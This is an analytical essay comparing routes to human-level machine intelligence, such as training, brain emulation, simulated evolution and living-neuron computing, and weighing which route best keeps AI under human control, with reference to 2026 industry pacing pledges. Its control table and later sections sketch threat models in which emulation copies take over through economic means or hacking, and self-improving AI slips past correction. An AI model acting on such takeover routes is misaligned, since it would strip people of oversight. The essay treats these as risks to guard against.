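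Combining answers to the three questions can turn up possibilities that the lists miss. Suppose the design can be copied or discovered, the improving can be done by people, machines, both or nobody in particular, and the thinking can happen in one machine, many machines, living tissue or a mixture. That makes 32 combinations. Some are silly, and most have no advocates. But in one of them, AI systems do nearly all the work of copying a brain. The first emulation might come about this way, since people could never correct the map of a whole human brain by hand.

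### Simulated evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, so perhaps a computer could do the same. Programmers would fill a virtual world with simple creatures, let the most successful reproduce with small random changes, and repeat this for a very long time. The New Atlantis reports a talk in which Chalmers called simulated evolution the most plausible way to get machines that create others more intelligent than themselves. He didn't expect people to manage it by direct methods.

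The obvious difficulty is the cost, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, tried to estimate. They assume that all the animals alive at any one time have about 10^25 neurons between them, and that the relevant evolution took a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need

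10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 operations a second

The full range runs from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how much detail the neurons need. A hundred thousand of today's AI chips manage very roughly 10^20. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same money will buy 10^37 in nearly a century. The range excludes the computing power needed to simulate the creatures' bodies and surroundings.

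Engineers could be much more efficient than evolution, which wasn't directed at intelligence and selected heavily for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* points out that backpropagation, the method developers use to train neural networks, offers a particularly large saving. Evolution makes random changes and keeps what survives, while backpropagation calculates how every parameter should change at once. For a network with ten billion parameters, this could make the search up to ten billion times faster.

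Ordinary training resembles simulated evolution but takes much less computation, so a list that includes training hardly needs a separate entry for simulated evolution. The two methods might produce systems with quite different aims, though. A model trained on human writing picks up human ideas about decency along with human faults, while simulated creatures that had competed for a billion virtual years would mostly have learned to beat one another.

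### Computing with living neurons

Vinge suggested that engineers could build composite systems, using living tissue for whatever they didn't yet understand well enough to build in hardware. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs described a small example. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered in electrodes and connected it to the video game Pong. Electrical pulses indicated where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. Rallies got longer within minutes, though the cells still played poorly.

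The list of six routes is incomplete, because the work by Kagan's team fits none of them. The team didn't scan a brain, merge a person with a machine or train a model in software.

Leaving out machines made of living neurons is not a very serious omission yet. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons, and without a blood supply, the cells in the middle of a large clump of tissue die. The main attraction of these machines is that neurons use very little energy. But they would be awkward to control, because an owner couldn't keep a backup, go back to the version that passed its tests or switch the machine off for a month. It would also be hard to rule out that the tissue could suffer.

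### Genetic enhancement

Vinge and Bostrom both included biological ways of making people more intelligent. The most discussed is embryo selection, in which parents create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose one using a genetic score. If the score explained a tenth of the variation in IQ, picking the best of ten embryos would add about five points on average, and probably less in practice, since such scores tend to predict IQ less well within families.

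*SRG 4*, the next instalment of the reading group's summary, describes the stronger methods that interested Bostrom more. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would carry out many rounds of selection within a single human generation. Genetic "spell-checking" would remove the harmful mutations that everyone carries. Bostrom thought such technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

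Genetic enhancement would produce more intelligent people, not machines, so it belongs on Vinge's and Bostrom's lists but not on a list of routes to human-level machine intelligence. It could contribute indirectly, because more intelligent people would presumably be better at AI research. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* shows this as an arrow from biological cognition to AI and emulation. The effect would take decades, since a child selected as an embryo this year would start a research career around 2050.

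A reader of *SRG 4* rewrote I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion to apply to people instead of machines. In this version, an "ultraintelligent person" could improve people better than anyone else can, so there would be an explosion of human intelligence, provided that the person was docile enough to explain how to keep such people under control. The reasoning is about as sound as Good's, but each round of improvement would take 20 years or more, so a century would allow at most five.

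### A paradigm nobody has thought of

For a truly new paradigm, the three questions are more useful than another entry on the list. We can't write an informative entry for something nobody has foreseen, but the questions would still have answers. Suppose somebody finds a way to train robots using only data from their own sensors, with no human text. We wouldn't need to know how the method works to see that its design is entirely discovered and that the robots won't have picked up human values by reading about them.

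### Whether many routes make arrival likely

Vinge gave the number of possible routes as a reason to be confident that greater-than-human intelligence would come. If one route fails, another may still succeed. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom made the same argument about superintelligence in 2014.

Suppose three routes each have a 50% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%.

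But the routes are not independent. Vinge noted that three of his four rely on progress in computer hardware. A minority at a 1992 workshop thought that single neurons might compute far more than people generally believed. If so, computers were then as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and Vinge accepted that his singularity might never come. Today's models do many human tasks on existing chips, so this now looks like a much smaller obstacle to training than to emulation. A major war, a long depression or a worldwide ban could still stop every route at once.

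Suppose there is a 20% chance of an obstacle that blocks all three routes, and each route still has a 50% chance overall. If the obstacle doesn't appear, each must then succeed with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) ≈ 0.76

A 20% chance of a shared obstacle therefore lowers the figure from 87.5% to 76%. A 40% chance lowers it to 60%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 50%, which makes three routes no better than one. If the chance of a shared obstacle is 20%, even a hundred more routes could not raise the figure above 80%.

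The failure of one route would also make another less likely to succeed. If the routes were independent, as the simple calculation assumes, the other route's chance would stay at 50%. With the possible shared obstacle, one failure doubles the probability that the obstacle exists, from 20% to 40%, and cuts the other route's chance to 37.5%.

A worse problem is that the number of routes depends on how the list divides them. Bostrom counts AI once, while Genewein and colleagues divide it into scaling, new paradigms and self-improvement. If a forecaster gave Bostrom's entry a 50% chance, then gave each of the three parts an independent 50% chance, her estimate for AI would rise to 87.5% although she had learned nothing. One commenter on *SRG 4* objected that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." That seems right for machine intelligence. Genetic enhancement doesn't produce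 a machine, and an interface needs a capable machine at the other end, so the main distinction left is between discovering a design and copying one.

Progress on one route can also help another, as when brain emulation research leads to neuromorphic AI. This raises the chance of reaching human-level machine intelligence, mostly by making AI research more likely to succeed.

The argument mattered more when no single route seemed likely to succeed. If you already think training has a 95% chance of reaching human level, an independent route with a 10% chance raises the total only to 95.5%.

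### What evolution proves

Moravec argued from 1976 onwards that evolution gives people good reason to expect human-level machines. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and in his view animals and people do the same for intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a similar argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means.
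2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level machines before long.
3. So people probably will be able to.

The second step is the weak one because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it also assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, and that whatever was not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. Someone who is confident that engineers can build intelligence without extreme difficulty, however hard it was for evolution, doesn't need the argument. Knowing that something is possible also doesn't tell you when you will manage it, since people watched birds fly for thousands of years before they built the first aeroplane.

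Their main objection is to the assumption about evolution. Whether creatures as intelligent as people evolve sooner or later on most planets with life or on only one such planet in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it happened. This is an observation selection effect, so our own existence may be poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, but how poor depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Your existence then doesn't favour the theory that intelligence evolves easily over the theory that it evolves rarely, as long as both imply that some observers exist somewhere. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also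 favour theories on which more observers exist. This strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, since that would fill the universe with observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to reaching this conclusion almost before looking at the evidence.

Those who reject the self-indication assumption have to look at the details of evolution instead. Octopuses are clever, and their last common ancestor with people was probably something like a flatworm. Observers need extraordinary luck only in their own line of descent, so if a flatworm's descendants needed such luck to become clever at all, we shouldn't expect a second clever line on the same planet.

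The lucky step could still have come earlier, with the first nervous systems, or later, between apes and people. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence might be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many of the ways this could be true. The evolutionary argument should therefore make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

The selection effect also doesn't weaken the claim that human-level machines are *possible*. Even if human intelligence was a one-in-10^1000 fluke, it exists in ordinary matter. The fluke would make a design very hard to discover from scratch, but not to copy. Chalmers argues separately that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a good enough emulation would be a human-level AI. This argument holds however lucky evolution was, although it gives no reason to expect a quick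 result.

Training benefits from copying too, because human text was written by minds that evolution had already produced. A language model doesn't have to invent language, arithmetic or the idea of a plan. The possibility that evolution was very lucky is therefore a serious objection to simulated evolution, but a much weaker one to training, the method companies use.

### Arguments that no route can succeed

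Some philosophers and scientists think that machines can't reach human level. Several of their objections are weaker if we judge a system by what it can do. John Searle argued that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. He may be right, but Chalmers replies that a machine that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought doesn't consist of following symbolic rules. That was a good objection to the AI programs of 1972, but it has little force against neural networks, which developers don't build out of such rules.

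The physicist Roger Penrose has a more ambitious argument, which uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose that some program proves exactly the mathematical statements that a human mathematician can establish.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement that is true if the program is consistent, but that a consistent program of this kind can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that this statement is true.
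4. She can therefore establish something that the program can't, so she isn't equivalent to it.

The third step is wrong. She can see that the statement is true *if* the program never contradicts itself, but the program can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, she would have to know that the program never contradicts itself. A program that captured all of her mathematical ability would be immensely complicated, and she may have no way of checking this. Besides, the median person can't follow Gödel's proof, so a machine wouldn't need this ability to reach human level.

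Chalmers adds that Penrose's conclusion would not exclude every artificial mind. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could try to build devices that use the same processes. Ordinary software, including emulations, would not work, but growing neurons on a chip would seem a reasonable approach.

Others hold that the brain is not a mechanical system, usually because they believe in a non-physical mind. If they are right, brain emulation would fail. But today's models can already do many of the tasks that people once thought required a mind, so those tasks don't seem to need anything non-physical.

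A newer objection comes from the theory of computation. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who can use any learning method and sample as much human behaviour as she likes. She only has to find a program that does slightly better than chance at responding to situations as people would. They proved that no efficient method can do this in general, unless a widely held conjecture about hard computational problems is false.

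Genewein and colleagues think that limits of this kind often matter little in practice. No computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are far too many possible games, but programs that use approximations play better than any human. Often the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find it and run it, so theory can seldom rule out a useful one in advance. This is a good reply to most impossibility results, but it doesn't fully answer van Rooij and colleagues, who already allow the engineer a very poor approximation.

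The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy gave a better answer the same year. The proof covers every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns as scrambled as a secret code. Human behaviour has far more structure than that, and a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter. For example, DeepMind's language model Chinchilla gave the correct token a probability of about 14%, while a blind guess among its roughly 32,000 possible tokens would have been right about 0.003% of the time. Predicting text is only a small part of behaving like a person, and nobody has proved that the rest is easy to learn. But the theorem doesn't show that it is hard, and it doesn't apply to copying a brain.

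## Does it matter for control which route comes first?

The answers to the four control questions differ a good deal across the six routes, and no route has good answers to all four.

| Route | Where do the aims come from? | Can people see what it does? | Can they correct or stop it? | Do they keep the power to do so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Whatever training rewards, which may not be what developers intend | Partly, from its actions and written reasoning | Yes before release, less easily if it learns in use | Developers do, the public hardly does |
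| Self-improvement | Earlier models, with a risk of drift | Less and less as research speeds up | Yes, if somebody notices in time | The leading company might |
| Emulation | The scanned person, if the copy is accurate | Every neuron, but not what the activity means | Easily, but it may wrong a person | Whoever owns the computers does |
| Merger | The person, the software and its maker | Partly, and the maker may see more than the user | Only by harming the user, if the merger is deep | Merged people might, if the maker lets them |
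| Cooperation | People, if they understand the choices | As much as they have time to check | Yes, at least on paper | Only while other people insist on it |
| Collective | Instructions, plus whatever the group develops | Messages, if there aren't too many | Often there is no single off switch | Less and less as institutions stop needing people |

The order matters if the first route to succeed affects what comes next. For example, emulated engineers might build a safer trained model than living engineers could, or a trained model might map the first human brain. But the six routes aren't all mutually exclusive, since one project can follow several at once. The main open question is whether the first human-level machine will be a trained model or a copied brain.

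### Speeding up the safer technology

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed that society should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that could wipe people out, and speed up technologies that protect against them. He called this principle differential technological development. The order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast they arrive. If somebody is going to release an engineered virus in ten years, a vaccine ready in nine years is worth far more than one ready in eleven. Bringing both the virus and the vaccine forward by five years would gain nothing.

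Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, found the principle hard to disagree with but complained that Bostrom gave little guidance on which technologies to speed up, or how. Bostrom did think faster progress in computer chips was probably bad, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading group's summary of his book. Plentiful computing power lets developers succeed by brute force without understanding what they are building, and it gives small, careless projects a better chance. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today might prefer faster progress, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying this century.

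Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, favours routes that force developers to understand their own work. He would rather they derived AI from mathematics than borrowed methods from the brain. He thinks it would be best if people first made themselves more intelligent and their institutions wiser. Machine intelligence would then arrive sooner, because cleverer people would do better computer science, but more competent people would be in charge when it came. Genetic enhancement takes at least a generation, though, so it is probably too late for that plan.

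### Emulation first or AI first

Bostrom's main example of the principle was whether to speed up brain emulation so that it arrives before AI. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. People know how humans behave, so they could predict an emulation better than an AI.
2. An emulation would inherit human motives.
3. The change would be slower if emulations came first, which would give people more time to react.

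Two other premises count against it:

1. Work on emulation would probably produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation.
2. Even if emulations did come first, people would still face a dangerous transition to AI later.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people and could use the same methods on brain emulations. There is no comparable profession for AI. However, this knowledge applies to unmodified humans. If an employer edited an emulation to make her work harder, nobody would know what else had changed. Bostrom also thought developers could design an AI to be easy to understand, which nobody can do with a brain.

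**Human motives.** A copy of a person might be accurate enough to do her job before it was accurate enough to keep her kindness, and companies might stop improving it at that point. People aren't reliably kind anyway. One reader of *Superintelligence 27* recommended studying elephants as a model, since they are intelligent and neither hunt nor make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

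Emulation might bring a slower change, because the first emulations would be faster and more numerous than people but not much cleverer. Eth adds that the brain is messy and hard to improve, so an emulation could not easily rewrite itself into something far more intelligent. But the change could also be very sudden, because a nearly finished emulation may be useless, and computers may be ready to run millions of copies by the time scanning works. *Superintelligence 27* calls it unclear which route would bring the slower transition.

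**Brain-inspired AI.** Salamon lists hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three main requirements for emulation, and all three would also speed up brain-inspired AI. Bostrom expected such AI to appear before even a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind. Brain-inspired AI arriving first would be the worst outcome, because it could be as messy as a brain without a person's compassion. Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve, with brain-inspired AI at the bottom and emulation at the top.

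A partial success could therefore be worse than not trying, because AI developers could use half-finished brain research immediately, while any safety benefit would have to wait for a working emulation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if emulations come first, 30% if ordinary AI does and 40% if brain-inspired AI does. If a project to speed up emulation leads to brain-inspired AI whenever it fails, it has to succeed more than half the time to reduce the risk.

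Eth suggests speeding up only the research that helps emulation more than it helps brain-inspired AI. Emulation requires detailed knowledge of one brain, while brain-inspired AI requires general principles. He therefore favours tiny probes that could record what happens inside synapses in a living brain. This is a sensible way to choose research, but he acknowledges that the probes would help neuroscience in general, and so would also help brain-inspired AI to some extent.

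AI built from scratch does not have to work like a brain, so it could eventually become more powerful than any brain emulation. If emulations came first, people would have to survive two dangerous transitions, the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI. They would face only one if AI came first, because emulations that arrived later would be the weaker technology.

Let e be the risk from the arrival of emulations, a the risk from AI that ordinary people build, and b the risk from AI that emulations help to build. Emulation first is safer if

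(1 − e)(1 − b) > 1 − a

If the risk from AI is 30% when AI comes first, and emulations carry a 10% risk of their own, then developing emulations first is safer only if it lowers the later risk from AI to below about 22%. Emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by about a quarter to offset the risk they add.

Eth thinks people could choose intelligent and ethical volunteers for brain scanning, and that the resulting emulations could think quickly and give an AI far more feedback about human values than living people could. Salamon describes a leading country that is four years ahead of its nearest rival. If its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures. Computers would also seem to improve very slowly from their perspective, so they could study each generation of AI for longer.

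Her figure depends heavily on speed. Thousands of chips must exchange signals at every step of a simulation, so the first emulations might run only a few times faster than people. At five times human speed, the four-year lead would amount to 20 years. It also matters who chooses the volunteers. In Robin Hanson's competitive economy of copies, employers would choose the most profitable ones, and Eth concedes that firms under such pressure might treat safeguards as a luxury. So the argument for emulation first is strongest if one careful project is well ahead, and fairly weak if many companies can make copies.

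Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that, in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. People who attend such workshops aren't a neutral sample. Five years later, Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but he was unsure about the total risk once the second was included.

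### What AI's lead changes

In May 2023 about thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether to speed up brain emulation because AI was advancing so fast. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), this would be worthwhile only if human-level AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and the effort would not create other serious risks.

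The first condition looks doubtful now that Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and OpenAI's president believes it is already here. The second condition was always optimistic. One workshop speaker, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, but more than three years later nobody has emulated a worm. The workshop's three winning projects received $6,000 in total, about as much as Anthropic now spends on computing in five seconds.

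Slowing AI until emulation caught up would take a very long time. If training would otherwise reach human level in five years and emulation needs thirty, AI research would have to proceed at a sixth of its present speed for thirty years. *Superintelligence 27* lists close timing among the conditions that favour promoting emulation, and this condition does not hold.

In principle, though, emulation now compares better with AI than it did in 2014, because the AI that is arriving first lacks one of the main advantages Bostrom saw in developing AI first. He argued that programmers might understand what they had designed, and might even prove theorems about how it would behave. Developers of trained models can do neither. These models are closer to his brute-force route, which he considered undesirable because it can succeed without much understanding. They don't fit on Eth's curve either. Their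 internal workings are as hard to follow as Eth feared those of brain-inspired AI would be, but they have learned something about human values from human writing.

The danger of spillover from emulation research to AI has also changed. Today's models learn poorly from practice, which brains do very well, so a half-finished emulation project might supply what they most lack. But AI companies are already working on this problem with far larger budgets than neuroscientists have, and may not need the help.

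AI is now more likely to come first and help people build emulations. Salamon suggested that a partly controlled AI could produce emulations, which would then help make more advanced AI. But even with excellent AI researchers, technicians would need months to prepare and scan a brain, and they would want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. Self-improving AI could change a great deal in that time. Emulations might therefore arrive too late to supervise the transition unless people paused AI development to wait for them.

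Emulations would also be expensive. By the earlier estimate, even a simplified one would need at least 4,500 chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, one worker of ordinary ability would cost at least $9,000 an hour. A company would have no commercial reason to wait for such a worker, and a government would pay that much only if it trusted her far more than any trained model.

### Whether anyone can choose a route

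Competition is the main reason to think that nobody can choose which route comes first. A company that switched from training to a slower, safer route would lose its customers and most of its staff to companies that kept training. Governments face similar pressure from one another. Even if every company preferred a safer route, each might keep training because it expected the others to.

Choosing one route is also difficult because progress on one helps the others. It would be hard to ban brain-inspired AI while supporting brain mapping, since anyone could use a published map. Even the co-improvement that Weston and Foerster propose would probably lead to an AI that can improve itself, so a society that chose this cooperative route could still end up on the self-improvement route it had rejected.

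But conditions are now unusually favourable for influencing which route comes first. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they depend on scarce advanced chips from very few suppliers. A government could supervise ten data centres, but not every programmer in the world. A leading company can also stop for a while, as OpenAI has shown. It paused training twice in the late summer of 2026, then shelved a finished model, and is still one of the leaders.

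These pauses lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence that a company could stop training for years. They also delayed training rather than replacing it. Choosing between forms of training would be much easier than abandoning it. Developers can decide whether a model reasons in readable text, whether it keeps learning after release and whether it may start work on its successor without permission. Each choice has drawbacks, but none requires a company to give up its business. These choices affect the answers in the table at least as much as the route does.

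### The attempt to set a pace in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

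Admitting evaluators is the easiest part of this plan because a company gives up some secrecy but not much speed. Whichever company was ahead, or thought it soon would be, would lose the most from coordinating the pace. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break competition law unless a government permits it.

President Trump rejected guardrails within days of the essay. Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and CBS News later quoted him saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model that worries it. But Amodei's concern was that the whole industry was moving too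 fast, and the delay does not show that the company would respond to that by holding back a model it considered safe.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

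If each of the six companies had a 90% chance of keeping a burdensome promise, independently of the others, the chance that all six would keep it would be only 53%. In reality, their decisions would affect one another. A company is more likely to keep its word if it can see that its competitors are keeping theirs, so an auditor who reports publicly could help even without legal powers. But one visible breach could lead the other companies to break their promises too.

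In October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". OpenAI resumed training and brought in its outside assessors. In November its leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards work before a model passes a set level of ability. This requirement could slow the whole industry if governments adopted it. The accord and the outside assessments do not limit how fast anyone may train.

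The companies have therefore taken most of the steps each could take alone, but far fewer of those that require them to act together. All six signatories are also American. The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents in September and agreed to talk again by November, but they are still a long way from a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

### Control by humanity and control by a few

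A few owners could keep control of AI while nearly everyone else lost it, as with the obedient system that has a single owner. These owners might still treat most people better than a machine that had taken over would, since they would be human and have families, but many human rulers have been tyrants.

Bostrom argued that one AI project might get so far ahead that it could achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were. Brundage quotes Hanson's reply that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no project could outgrow the rest of the world. That was a good reply when people had to improve each skill separately. But automated AI research might be one place to improve intelligence, since it could improve the methods behind all the other skills.

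Self-improvement therefore concentrates power more than any other route. Ordinary training concentrates it less, because the falling cost of matching last year's models lets other companies follow.

Emulation could concentrate power in a different way. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that one copied brain could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. Eth is reassured that none of the billions of human-level minds already in the world has taken it over. But someone who could run a million copies of herself would need far less help from people who might refuse. Salamon warned that a single clan of copies might take over by economic means or by hacking. Laws that let anyone be copied, but only in small numbers, would reduce this danger if governments could enforce them.

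Merger gives an advantage to the first people who can afford implants and to the companies that maintain them. Cooperation spreads power more widely because it requires many people who understand the work and could refuse to do it, but that protection disappears if AI can do the work without them. In a collective, who holds power depends on who owns the parts. No single owner controls a market of agents with thousands of owners, though everyone might gradually lose influence over it. But a million copies that take orders from one company give its management an obedient workforce.

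Several powers are not necessarily safer than one. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom saw it as a disadvantage that a slower transition tends to leave several powers in competition. A single power could stop a dangerous race, while competitors might each cut back on safety to avoid falling behind. A reader of *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* suggested that a world with several powers could still end up with one after decades or centuries.

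The small number of AI companies is both useful and dangerous for human control. Six companies are much easier to slow down than six thousand, so a government that wanted to set the pace might try to keep the number small. It could even allow only one laboratory to train the most advanced models, which would end the race within its borders. But whoever ran that laboratory would have no competitor to expose their mistakes, and staff who refused an order would have nowhere else to take their skills. The laboratory would need outside inspectors with the power to halt its work, appointed by people accountable to the public.
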